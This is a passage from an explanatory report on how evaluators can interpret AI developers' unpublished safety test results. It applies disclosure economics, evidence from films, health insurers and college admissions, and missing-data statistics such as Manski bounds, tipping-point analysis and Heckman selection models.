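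Sometimes the score itself could help an attacker, for example by showing which of a model's safeguards is weakest. A developer could reduce that risk by combining several categories into one score, or by fixing the weakness before publishing.

**Test contamination.** Maple and colleagues also kept their set of attacks secret to stop developers from tailoring models to the test. Publishing a score carries very little of this risk.

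**Trade secrets.** Companies often have commercial reasons for withholding facts that investors would like to know. Smith cites research showing that American companies frequently redact parts of the contracts they must file with the financial regulator. According to Smith, the incentive to withhold news depends on whether good news for the company is also good news for its competitors. Figures that reveal strong demand for a product can attract rivals, while evidence of a company's technical lead may discourage them. A rival would learn little about how to build a better model from most safety scores. It could learn a lot from a detailed account of a new training method that made the model safer, or from the results of tests of how well the model does AI research.

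**Legal exposure.** A published weakness could help someone who later sues the developer, by showing that the developer knew about it. Concealing the weakness could look even worse in court. Studies of shareholder lawsuits disagree about which risk is greater. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski describe two from 1994, one suggesting that early warnings deter lawsuits and the other finding the opposite. A 2005 study by Field, Lowry and Shu tried to allow for companies being more likely to issue warnings when they expect lawsuits. It found some evidence that early disclosure lowers the risk of being sued, and none that warnings trigger lawsuits. All three studies concerned news that affects share prices, so they are only a rough guide to the different claims a developer would face if its model injured someone.

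The threat of lawsuits can also change which results are missing. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, a company publishes good news, hides moderately bad news, and publishes very bad news because it expects to pay heavily if hidden news of that kind comes out later. If AI developers behave the same way, the missing results are poor but not the worst, and an evaluator who assumes the worst will be too harsh.

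### Who bears the cost

The effect of a disclosure cost depends on which developers have to pay it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) argues that a cost prevents unraveling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosure for some companies. Verrecchia's fixed cost does so for any developer whose score is below c, because publishing would leave the developer worse off than if readers assumed a score of zero.

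The evenly spread scores can show how much this matters. In each of these cases the cost averages 0.1 over all developers:

- The cost rises with the score, from 0 for the worst model to 0.2 for the best. This might happen if good results reveal valuable techniques. A developer always keeps at least 80% of the benefit of its score, so unraveling continues all the way, and silence is worth 0.
- The cost is 0.1 for everyone. Silence is worth 0.1.
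- The cost falls with the score, from 0.2 for the worst model to 0 for the best. This might happen if bad results help attackers or plaintiffs. Developers with scores below 0.29 stay silent, and silence is worth 0.14.

Trade secrets are therefore a weaker excuse for a missing safety score than they first appear, at least if they matter most to the developers with the best results. Concerns about misuse and legal exposure better explain why a result is missing. But they matter most to developers with bad results, so an evaluator who accepts that explanation still has little reason to think the model is safe.

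In practice, readers may be unsure both whether the developer has a result and what publishing it would cost. With p at 0.9, adding a fixed publication cost of 0.1 raises the cutoff from 0.240 to 0.354 and the chance that a silent developer is withholding a result from 68% to 76%. The fair value of silence rises only from 0.240 to 0.254, because the additional developers who withhold results have better scores than those already withholding theirs.

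Each set of assumptions here leads to a single cutoff. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), however, analyses the two obstacles together in a different model and finds that several cutoffs can fit the same facts when nearly every company has something to disclose. Readers would then need some evidence of how companies usually behave before they could put a value on silence.

### Results that readers cannot check

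If nobody could catch false reports, a developer that scored 0.2 could announce 0.9, and neither silence nor publication would tell readers much. Grossman assumes that sellers make honest statements and explains why they would guarantee them. If buyers can easily check a claim, they will treat any seller who refuses to guarantee it as having said nothing. Outsiders can rarely check a safety score this easily, since they may need special access to the model as well as the developer's prompts and settings. The legal and reputational risks of inventing a score probably prevent most outright lies, but they do less to prevent weak testing, which can produce a reassuring score that the developer reports accurately.

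Grossman suggests that when buyers cannot check a product's quality, the seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers should then be suspicious of a seller who offers only partial cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate people for specified harms. This would work better for common harms like leaked data than for catastrophes, which are rare and could cost more than the developer can pay.

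A true score can also mislead if the developer chose it from several. Milgrom considered a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who has time for only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. In the ten-test example, a reader who reasoned this way would assume that each of the three missing scores is no higher than the lowest of the seven published.

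But Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data there are, while a reader of a system card often doesn't know how many runs or versions the developer chose from. Private testing on Chatbot Arena had the same problem. In an extreme case, where a model's score varied evenly between 0 and 1 from run to run, the expected score would be 0.5 for a single run and 0.91 for the best of ten.

Developers can leave out the date of a test as well as its score. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies people who have accurate observations of something that keeps changing, and who can pay to certify how old those observations are. People with recent observations pay for certification, and people with sufficiently old ones stay silent, however small the cost. If a system card omits the test date or the model version, a reader may reasonably suspect that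 the test was run on an early version.

### Readers who want different things

Unraveling also requires everyone to rank the results in the same order. Grossman assumes that all buyers are identical, and Milgrom assumes that any two results are either equally favourable or clearly ranked. Readers of AI results can rank them differently. A safety evaluator may welcome a model that refuses nearly all borderline chemistry requests, while a chemistry company would find it useless.

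Suppose a developer cares equally about two groups of readers. One group values a refusal score of x at x, and the other values it at 1 − x, so the two values always add up to 1. If both groups treat silence as average, each values it at 0.5, and the total is still 1. The developer therefore has nothing to gain or lose by publishing, and neither group can infer anything about the score from its silence.

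Where the interests overlap only partly, both very good and very bad results may go missing. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer in which a company wants to impress investors, but very good news could prompt someone else to act against it. In some equilibria the company publishes only moderate results. An AI developer could face the same problem with a test of hacking ability, because a high score might attract customers in the security business but also bring in regulators. A missing score on such a test may mean that the model is unusually capable, which is bad news to a safety evaluator, or that it did poorly.

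This is much less of a problem for tests where readers agree on which result is better. Hardly anyone wants a model that deceives its users, so a missing result for deception is easier to interpret.

### Developers that choose not to test

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a company has a result. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to run a test, and they may skip one because early versions of the model did badly. The untested models are then worse than average, so silence is worth less than the formula implies. If p is 0.9 and the untested models would average 0.3 instead of 0.5, while the held results are still evenly spread, the fair value of silence falls from 0.240 to 0.170.

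If the developer gave a sound reason in advance for skipping the test, the untested models need not be worse than the others. If it tested every model except one and never explained the omission, the lower figure is more realistic.

### What proof of testing would change

Many of these difficulties arise because readers don't know which tests the developer ran. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this uncertainty as the common theme of several models in which unraveling fails. In these models, readers don't know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender cannot prove that it has no more.

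If developers could prove that they had not run a test, an evaluator could score them separately from those that had run it and stayed silent. With p at 0.9, their score would rise from 0.240 to 0.5, provided that they had not skipped the test because they expected to do badly. If publishing cost nothing, the original unraveling argument would then apply to the developers that had run the test, and all but the very worst would publish. If publishing cost them 0.1, the evaluator would score their silence at 0.1.

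Evaluators may not have to force developers to provide this proof. An untested developer gains 0.26 by proving that it has no result, so it should be willing to do so unless the burden of proving it outweighs that gain. As untested developers come forward, a larger share of those still silent have something to hide, and readers can lower their estimate of them. The most important condition is that a credible form of proof exists.

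It is harder to prove that a test did not happen than that it did, because a developer can leave a run out of its records. Outside testers could confirm how many runs they carried out and on which versions. For internal tests, an auditor could compare the developer's list with its computing logs. Preregistration, a dated public list of the planned tests and outcomes, would make it obvious when a planned result is missing. A developer could still try out a test before registering it, so preregistration works best with a check on earlier runs.

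Proof of testing would not make the scores reliable or settle disagreements about which scores are good. It could also make some developers less willing to test, because they could no longer hide a bad result.

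## Do real audiences mark down those who stay silent?

Even a minority of trusting readers can prevent unraveling. Economists have tested how suspicious people are of silence, both in the laboratory and in markets such as films and health insurance. Most of the evidence suggests that people are less suspicious than they should be.

### Readers who trust silence too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory directly. In their experiment, a sender decides whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acts on what the sender has or hasn't said. They also asked both players about their beliefs.

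Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions closely matched their own beliefs, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they had repeated feedback. Senders in this game always had something to disclose, so receivers could not excuse a silent sender as possibly having nothing to report.

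Film studios face a similar choice when they decide whether to show a film to critics before its release, and sometimes they don't. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, by the economists Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, explains why the theory should apply. Studios usually know from test audiences how good a film is. A screening for critics costs thousands of dollars, while the median production budget is $35 million. Audiences should therefore assume that an unreviewed film is bad, and studios should withhold only the very worst films from critics.

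Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, examined all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics. Critics later gave these films an average of about 30 out of 100, and none scored as high as 67. After allowing for quality, budget, advertising, number of cinemas, genre and other factors, the withheld films earned about 20–30% more than comparable films that critics had seen. The published version of the companion paper (2012) gives 10–30%. If audiences had judged the unreviewed films correctly, withholding a film would have made no difference to its revenue.

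Two other findings suggest that audiences had expected too much of the withheld films. Viewers rated them about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of similar quality. The extra revenue was also smaller in foreign markets, particularly Mexico, where films often opened after American reviews had come out.

The comparison doesn't prove that withholding a film raised its revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold. It seems unlikely that they were simply withholding bad films with excellent trailers. Heavy marketing should have helped such films, but the more heavily marketed withheld films did worse. Matching each withheld film with others that studios were similarly likely to withhold gave an even larger difference, of roughly 35–55%. The difference was not statistically significant for 2000–2005 alone, when studios withheld only about 6% of films, but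 it was larger and clearer for 2006–2009, when they withheld about 18%.

Brown and colleagues explain the results by how many steps of reasoning people take. A moviegoer who takes no steps assumes that an unreviewed film is average, and each step of the unraveling argument lowers that estimate. In the earlier draft, the model that best fitted the data had moviegoers taking 1.12 steps on average, while studios acted as if moviegoers took about eight. The studios overestimated their audiences' reasoning and could have withheld more films than they did. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios gradually learned this, which would explain why they withheld more films later in the decade.

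Some moviegoers probably didn't know that critics hadn't seen the film, while others may have known and thought nothing of it. The studio benefits in both cases, but a notice saying "not shown to critics" would do more to help the people who didn't know.

### Markets where many sellers stay silent

Nutrition labels were voluntary on most American foods until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used labels and supermarket sales data to compare salad dressings before and after the change. Every low-fat dressing already had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. A missing label was therefore a reliable sign of a fattier dressing, as the theory predicts. But the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, and the fattest ones lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry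 a label.

The lost sales do not by themselves show that shoppers had been naive. Suppose that unlabelled dressings contained between 10 and 20 grams of fat per serving, and that shoppers correctly assumed an average of 15. A 20-gram dressing would still lose sales once it was labelled. The makers of the 10-gram dressings had not labelled them voluntarily, which is better evidence against full unraveling. Labelling was cheap and credible, so they should have gained by distinguishing their dressings from the 20-gram ones. Either shoppers weren't suspicious enough of unlabelled dressings to make labelling worthwhile, or too few cared about the difference.

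Many American health insurers stayed silent even when an independent body was ready to check their results. Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives* (2005) studies health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that steer patients to particular doctors. From 1991 an HMO could apply for accreditation by the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit. By the end of 1998 only 36% of HMOs had applied, though they covered 69% of HMO patients. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation, which may have put off some smaller plans. But NCQA charged plans nothing to join its separate public release of quality scores, and only about 30% joined each year from 1996 to 1998.

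Counties with more competing HMOs were more likely to have at least one that applied for accreditation, but a smaller share of their HMOs applied. Jin attributes this to HMOs using disclosure to stand out from their rivals, with some choosing to compete in other ways. The same local conditions could affect both the number of HMOs and their willingness to disclose, so the correlation may not be causal. Still, it suggests that some silence reflects a company's market position as well as its quality.

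Health plans with low quality scores were also more likely to stop publishing them. In *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002) followed 329 plans that published their scores in 1997. The next year, 161 (49%) stopped. The odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for plans in the bottom third for quality as for those in the top third. Among plans that published in 1998, the ratio was 5.7. These comparisons use each plan's score from the year before it stopped publishing, because later scores were not public.

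Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing their scores still sent them to NCQA. These plans had already paid to collect the results, so the cost of measurement cannot explain why they stopped publishing. They also had little reason to fear being penalized for this. Until shortly before the study appeared, NCQA let plans keep their scores private and remain fully eligible for accreditation. Large employers, which buy insurance for thousands of people and can afford expert advice, chose plans mainly on price and made limited use of quality data.

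Neither study measured how many customers a plan lost by staying silent, so they are only indirect evidence about readers. Jin cites research showing that consumers respond to a plan's overall rating but not to its scores on specific measures. If so, many consumers would not notice that one measure was missing.

Voluntary disclosure seems to have worked better for restaurants in Los Angeles County. Officials gave restaurants hygiene grade cards after inspections, but only some cities required restaurants to display them. According to Jin, a 2003 study with Phillip Leslie found that hygiene improved substantially under both rules, with little practical difference between them, possibly because customers knew that restaurants had grades and what the cards looked like, so they could easily notice when one was missing.

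### Senders who misjudge the reader

In the laboratory, senders predicted quite well how receivers would treat their silence. College applicants predicted this much less accurately when Dartmouth College made test scores optional in 2020, and some withheld scores that would have improved their chances.

A 2024 study by four Dartmouth researchers, Elizabeth Cascio, Bruce Sacerdote, Doug Staiger and Michele Tine, found that many lower-income applicants had withheld their test scores because they wrongly believed the scores were too low. Admissions officers would have taken the same scores as evidence that a student had overcome difficult circumstances and could do well at Dartmouth. The researchers' memo refers to hundreds of less-advantaged applicants in this position. They could examine the withheld scores because colleges can see them once admissions are over, as Barrington Hills Observer's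 *A top college reinstates the SAT and we commend them* (2024) explains. Outsiders can rarely do the same with withheld AI safety results.

Sacerdote told KSJD that disadvantaged students had submitted scores at far lower rates than others (*Dartmouth will again require SAT, ACT scores*, 2024). Dartmouth judges scores against the norms at each applicant's high school, but City Journal points out that applicants could not know how such an adjustment would affect their own application. Dartmouth then brought back the test requirement. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) sets out the evidence.

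The unraveling argument assumes that the person with the result knows how the reader will judge it. The Dartmouth applicants did not, so they withheld scores that would have helped them. If the reader had assumed the worst about every missing score, this mistake would have hurt the applicants more.

Admissions officers, who read applications professionally, do not appear to have treated silence this harshly. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) found that elite colleges enrolled more students with low scores and high grades after tests became optional, even though they still had plenty of high-scoring applicants. Many of the low scorers presumably applied without their scores. A college can hardly treat a missing score as proof of failure after telling applicants they may omit it.

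An AI developer could make the same mistake as the applicants. Suppose a company's model for security researchers scores 0.60 on a test of refusing harmful requests. The company withholds the score because ordinary chatbots get 0.80. But the evaluator would have compared the model with other security tools, which average 0.50, and been impressed.

Such mistakes also raise the value of silence. In Dye's model, silence is worth 0.240 when developers have a result nine times in ten. If one in ten of the developers with results withholds them by mistake, whatever the score, silence is worth 0.304. The value rises because more of the silent developers have ordinary results. Evaluators could prevent some of these mistakes by publishing the comparisons and adjustments they use.

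### Readers of AI safety reports

There appears to be no published experiment on how readers of AI safety reports interpret a missing result. We can use evidence from other fields to identify what might go wrong, but not to estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

Professional evaluators are probably more suspicious than moviegoers or shoppers. The compilers of an AI scorecard check for each item on a list, so they will at least notice what is missing. But expertise does not guarantee that people will act on the gaps they notice. NCQA knew which health plans were keeping their scores private and accredited them anyway, and large employers cared more about price. A company choosing an AI model may likewise care most about cost and ability.

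Customers who ignore missing safety results, like trusting readers, let developers with middling scores stay silent. Evaluators should therefore expect hidden scores to be somewhat better than they would be if everyone were suspicious of silence.

Readers of AI reports will probably learn less from experience than moviegoers, who find out within two hours how bad an unreviewed film is. An evaluator may never see the score that a developer withheld. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so there are few cases to learn from, and by the time a hidden result comes out, the developer may have replaced the model. But with so few companies, an evaluator can follow each one closely. McCormick and colleagues learned a good deal by checking which plans had scored badly just before they stopped publishing. When a developer stops reporting a safety test, an evaluator could likewise check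 how its previous model scored.

The biggest difference is that a reader of a system card may not know that a result is missing, whereas filmgoers know that most films get reviews, and a shopper can see that the next bottle has a label. A reader who does notice may be right to judge an AI developer less harshly than a film studio, because the developer may have no result to report. Leniency is a mistake only if it goes beyond what that possibility justifies.

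An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could test three versions of the same system card on auditors, corporate buyers and members of the public. One version would leave out a test, one would mark it "not run" and one would mark it "run but not published". Readers would then estimate the missing score. If their estimates were much higher when the test was left out than when it was marked "run but not published", a clearer label would make readers more suspicious of withheld results. To find out whether readers were suspicious enough, the researchers would need to know the real score and how often developers had withheld such results.

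## What can statistics recover when results are missing because they are bad?

An evaluator who has only seven of ten scores must decide what to assume about the other three. Medical statisticians have faced this problem for decades, since patients drop out of trials, often because the treatment isn't helping them. They have several methods for estimating an average from incomplete results, but all but the most cautious methods rely on an assumption about the missing results that nobody can check against the published ones.

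### Why published scores cannot explain the gaps

The three classes of missing data come from a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, define them formally. Let y be the full set of scores, made up of the published scores (y_obs) and the missing ones (y_mis). Let x be known facts about the models, such as their size, and let r be the pattern of gaps, with a 1 for each published score and a 0 for each missing one. The classes differ in what the probability of r depends on:

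- Missing completely at random: P(r | x, y) = P(r | x)
- Missing at random: P(r | x, y) = P(r | x, y_obs)
- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(r | x, y) depends on y_mis, even after allowing for x and y_obs

If scores are missing at random, an analyst can usually ignore the process that produced the gaps, because the probability of the observed data splits into one part about the scores and another about the gaps. If scores are missing not at random (MNAR), the probability doesn't split this way, and ignoring that process generally biases the answer.

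A simple example shows why the data cannot tell the analyst which case applies. Suppose 100 developers each run the same pass-or-fail test for deception, and 70 publish their results. Here are two possible worlds:

| | Published passes | Published fails | Hidden passes | Hidden fails | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| World B | 56 | 14 | 4 | 26 | 60% |

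In World A, developers publish 70% of passes and 70% of fails, so results are missing completely at random. In World B, they publish 93% of passes but only 35% of fails. In both worlds, a reader sees 56 passes, 14 fails and 30 missing results. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help the reader tell the two worlds apart.

Molenberghs and colleagues proved that every missing-not-at-random (MNAR) model has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the published data exactly as well. To construct it, they replace the MNAR model's predictions about the missing values, which the published data cannot test, with the ones that would hold if the data were missing at random. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) restates the result for any joint distribution of values and gaps. A statistical test can therefore favour one kind of missingness over the other only if the analyst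 has already assumed a particular kind of model.

AI researchers sometimes check whether missing results follow a pattern before discarding incomplete records. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that 181 of 4,576 models on a public leaderboard lacked complete results. The gaps were unrelated to model size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns dropped those models. The check was worth doing, but it could not rule out that the missing scores were unusually low. Dropping the models was fairly safe mainly because they made up only 4% of the total.

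### Bounds that need no assumption about the gaps

The most cautious approach is to work out every average that the missing results could produce. The economist Charles Manski developed this method from 1989 onwards. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the reasoning, which starts from a simple identity:

overall mean = (share published × mean of published) + (share missing × mean of missing)

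The overall mean depends on one unknown, the mean of the missing results, which must lie somewhere on the scale. In the ten-test example, the seven published scores average 0.80, and every score lies between 0 and 1. If the three missing scores are all 0, the overall mean is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56. If they are all 1, it is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86. The pass mark of 0.70 is between these two values, so we cannot tell from the published scores alone whether the model passes.

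The range is 0.30 wide, the same as the share of missing results. Adding more tests would not narrow it if developers still left out 30% of the results.

The available-case score, which averages only the published results, is 0.80. It equals the overall mean only if the three missing scores also average 0.80. Manski argues that such assumptions are rarely credible unless the researcher controls how the data arise, as in a randomised experiment with no dropouts. More generally, he argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

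Ignoring missing results can be reasonable when there are few of them and the evaluator runs the tests. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks language models by how repetitive their writing is, averages the available outputs and doesn't penalise missing ones. Only 1.15% of outputs were missing, and a second ranking based on the scenarios that all 18 models had completed had the same top and bottom. But a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one category. GPT-5.6 Luna lacked 77 of its 270 outputs for workplace chat, or 29%, so its score in that category was much less certain than its overall score.

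Whether bounds are too wide to be useful depends on the decision. Excessive width is a common objection to them, and it led the statistician William Cochran to play down in 1977 a similar worst-case calculation for surveys that he had helped propose in 1954. But if a developer's published results average 0.80 and the pass mark is 0.70, it is certain to pass as long as no more than 12.5% of its results are missing, even if every missing result is scored as zero. With ten tests, it would still pass with one result missing, but with two missing it could pass or fail.

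An evaluator can narrow the bounds by adding an assumption that readers can judge. For example, if no comparable model has scored below 0.50 on any of the three missing tests, the evaluator can assume the same of this model. Its overall mean would then be at least 0.71, and it would pass.

### How bad would the missing results have to be?

Another approach is to assume that the missing results are worse than the published ones by some amount, then vary that amount. Statisticians call this a pattern-mixture model because it treats published and missing results as two groups with different averages. *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* favours it partly because regulators and trial statisticians find its assumptions easier to understand than those of the alternatives.

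Let δ be how far the average missing score falls below the average published score. In the ten-test example, the overall mean is 0.80 − 0.3δ.

| Shift (δ) | Average of the three missing scores | Overall mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Pass |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.77 | Pass |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.74 | Pass |
| 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.70 | Tipping point |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Fail |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 | Fail |

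The tipping point is the shift at which the verdict changes. To pass, the model needs 7.0 points in total across ten tests. Its seven reported scores add up to 5.6, so the three missing scores must add up to at least 1.4, an average of about 0.47.

A model judged by its mean score can also pass despite a very low score on one test. In this calculation, if two of the missing scores were 0.80, the model would pass even with a zero on the third. An evaluator who considers one of the missing tests essential, such as a test for deception, should require a minimum score on that test. The verdict would then stay open until the developer published that result.

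When there are many models, each with different gaps, statisticians usually combine the shift with multiple imputation. *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random* (2025) lists three steps. The analyst fills each gap several times with values that would be plausible if the data were missing at random, shifts those values by δ, then analyses each completed dataset and combines the answers. The differences between the completed datasets show how much uncertainty the gaps add, which filling each gap only once would hide.

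The data cannot determine whether δ is 0.1 or 0.5, but readers can debate whether a specific tipping point is plausible. In a study of spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain, only 44% of patients attended every visit. *The Influence of Missing Data on Disabilities in Patients* found that the study's conclusion would change only if the absent patients were about 17 or 18 points worse on a disability scale than standard imputation predicted. A doctor who finds a gap that large implausible can accept the conclusion without knowing the actual gap. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) reports that drug regulators increasingly ask for such analyses when they suspect that patients left a trial for reasons related to their health.

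*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that matters on the scale used. Analysts can also ask experts for a plausible shift before the experts know how it affects the verdict.

The evidence is mixed on whether 0.33 is a large shift for AI. A shift of that size is far larger than the typical error in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions of published scores, but smaller than the jumps in some dangerous-ability scores when researchers improved on weak tests.

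Dye's disclosure model offers another way to judge the tipping point of 0.47. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the fair score for a missing result is below that point whenever the chance that the developer holds the result is above about 23%. On those assumptions, a moderate suspicion that the developer ran the missing tests would be enough to fail the AI model. But if comparable models all score between 0.6 and 1, no amount of suspicion would be enough, because the overall mean could not fall below 0.74. Knowing how similar models perform therefore matters at least as much as estimating the developer's honesty.

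When an evaluator compares two groups, the missing results in each may need a different shift. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed a trial of help to stop smoking in which 24% of outcomes were missing. It measured the benefit with an odds ratio, where a figure below 1 means less smoking in the treatment group. The ratio was 0.72 if the data were missing at random, 0.59 to 0.79 under moderate assumptions about the missing people, and 0.40 to 1.05 under extreme assumptions that could differ between the groups. Likewise, a ranking of two AI developers with the same number of missing results is least secure when one probably skipped the tests and the other probably ran them without reporting the results.

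### Counting a missing result as a failure

Smoking-cessation trials have a simpler convention, which is to count anyone who doesn't report back as still smoking. This is like scoring a missing safety result as zero. Jackson and colleagues estimated informally that about 80% of trial reports follow this convention.

Researchers can justify counting everyone who disappears from a quit-smoking study as a smoker in two ways. They may believe that all of these people are smoking. One hospital study supports this belief, because its researchers telephoned people who had missed appointments and found that all of them had gone back to smoking, but there were only about 50 of them. Alternatively, researchers may define success as "stopped smoking and reported it", which makes every missing person a failure. This definition requires no assumption about the missing people, but it answers a less useful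 question, since people benefit from stopping whether or not they report it. An AI evaluator could similarly define success as "passed the test and published the result", provided that readers don't mistake this for a measure of safety alone.

*An exploration of the missing data mechanism* (Jackson, Mason and colleagues, 2012) tested this belief with data from iQuit, an online trial in which 1,036 of 1,758 outcomes (59%) were missing. Of the people who responded, 22% had stopped smoking. Researchers had telephoned participants up to ten times and then tried one email where possible, so the records showed how hard each person was to reach. Using these records, Jackson and colleagues estimated that 14% to 19% of the missing people had stopped.

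The missing people had probably done slightly worse than those who responded, though the evidence for a difference was weak. The convention of counting them all as smokers gives an overall success rate of 9%, about half the 17% to 20% found by using the estimated rates for the missing people.

Evaluators of AI could similarly record how many requests it took to get each result. If results that arrive after the third request are much worse than those that arrive promptly, the results that never arrive are probably worse still. In iQuit, however, 43% of the 69 people who answered an email after one unsuccessful phone call had stopped smoking, compared with 23% of those who answered the first call.

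Counting missing results as failures gives each group its lowest possible score, but it can distort a comparison between groups in either direction. Floden and Bell (2019), in *Imputation strategies when a continuous outcome is to be dichotomized*, simulated trials in which about 30% of outcomes were missing at random. In one set of simulations, counting missing outcomes as failures overstated the difference between two treatments by as much as 8.5% and understated it by as much as 36.7%, depending on why patients dropped out. The bias from multiple imputation stayed below 7.3%.

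A comparison of two AI developers can go wrong in the same way. Suppose developer A publishes all ten results, with a mean of 0.60. Developer B runs only seven of the tests for lack of time and averages 0.80 on them, as it would on all ten. If the missing tests are scored as zero, B gets 0.56 and ranks below A, although B's model is safer.

### Modelling the decision to publish

The economist James Heckman took a more ambitious approach in 1979, which was to estimate from the data how strongly selection had distorted them. Heckman's selection model has two linked equations:

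- Score: y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the score expected from known facts and ε is everything else that affects it.
- Publication: the developer publishes if g(w) + u > 0, where w is the set of known influences on publication and u is everything else that affects the decision.

The model assumes that ε and u are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, unknown influences on publication are unrelated to the score. If ρ is positive, developers tend to publish results better than the known facts predict. The average published score is then too high by ρσλ, where σ is the standard deviation of ε and λ grows as publication becomes less likely.

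In the ten-test example, 70% of the results are published, which makes λ about 0.50. Suppose that σ is 0.20 and that nothing else is known about the tests. With ρ at 0.5, the published mean of 0.80 is about 0.05 too high, and the corrected mean is 0.75. Even with ρ at its maximum of 1, the corrected mean is just above 0.70, and the model barely passes. If σ is 0.30 instead, a ρ of 0.8 is enough to bring the mean down to 0.68. (With only ten tests, the actual mean could differ noticeably from these estimates.)

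The analyst can estimate ρ reliably only with an instrument, which is something that affects whether a developer publishes but has no other connection with the score. Without one, the estimate depends entirely on small departures of the published scores from a bell curve, which could have many other causes.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) tests a version of Heckman's model with and without an instrument, using simulated data in which ρ was 0.9 and σ was 0.5. Where data were scarcest, the model's average error was 0.002 with an instrument and 0.58 or 0.78 without one, depending on how Howe fitted it. The usual remedy of giving more weight to under-represented cases also failed, even when Howe supplied the true probability that each case would appear. The resulting intervals should have contained the truth 90% of the time but did so only 43% of the time, compared with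 89% for Heckman's model with an instrument.

In July 2026, Howe tried the model, without an instrument, on real AI results from Papers with Code, a public archive of benchmark scores that closed in 2025. The archive's tables are full of gaps because research papers usually report a new method's scores on only some of the standard datasets. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate of ρ went to its limit of 1 or −1, which would mean that the unknown reasons for reporting a score predicted it perfectly. Such an estimate is hard to believe and usually means that the data contain too little information to estimate ρ. The other estimates differed even in the direction of the bias. One pair of image-recognition datasets gave 0.87, suggesting that researchers reported their better results, while machine translation gave −0.90, suggesting the opposite. Howe presents these results as a warning about the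 method, not as a measurement of selective reporting.

Howe suggests two possible instruments for published benchmarks. Page limits at journals and conferences might force researchers to omit results regardless of the scores. A dataset's release date could also work, since researchers cannot report results on a test released after they finished their work. Neither is perfect, because researchers who are short of space will probably cut their least impressive results first, and newer tests may be harder.

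An evaluator could create a better instrument by choosing developers at random and asking them for a result. Suppose 90% of the developers that receive a request publish their scores, which average 0.70, while 50% of the others publish, with an average of 0.80. Because the choice was random, the two groups should be equally safe overall. For every 100 developers, the requests bring in 40 extra results, which must average about 0.58 to lower the mean from 0.80 to 0.70. This would be direct evidence that developers withhold worse results when nobody asks for them. The calculation assumes that a request never discourages a developer from publishing and doesn't change how developers test.

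The random requests would also tighten Manski's bounds. The true average is between 0.63 and 0.73 for the developers that received a request and between 0.40 and 0.90 for the others. Both groups have the same true average, so it must lie in both ranges, which means between 0.63 and 0.73. In Manski's example, the patients' chance of survival is between 0.4 and 0.7 according to the first doctor's records, 0.2 and 0.6 according to the second's, and 0.5 and 1 according to the third's. If the three groups of patients have the same chance, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6.

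### Unpublished studies

The statistician John Copas adapted Heckman's model to reviews that combine many studies of the same question. In his version, larger and more precise studies are more likely to be published, and a study's result may also affect whether it is published. *Using clinical trial registries to inform Copas selection model for publication bias* (Huang, Komukai and colleagues, 2020) explains that very different values of the model's parameters can fit the published studies almost equally well. Copas and a colleague therefore fixed some of the parameters and showed how the estimate changed as the assumed number of unpublished studies rose.

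Copas and Jackson later calculated the worst bias that a given number of unpublished studies could cause. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, give the formula. When all the studies are equally precise, it reduces to

largest bias = σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

where p is the share published, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. If p is 0.7, the largest bias is about 0.50σ. This is the same as Heckman's correction when ρ is 1, because the worst case in both is a strict cutoff, with every result below it withheld.

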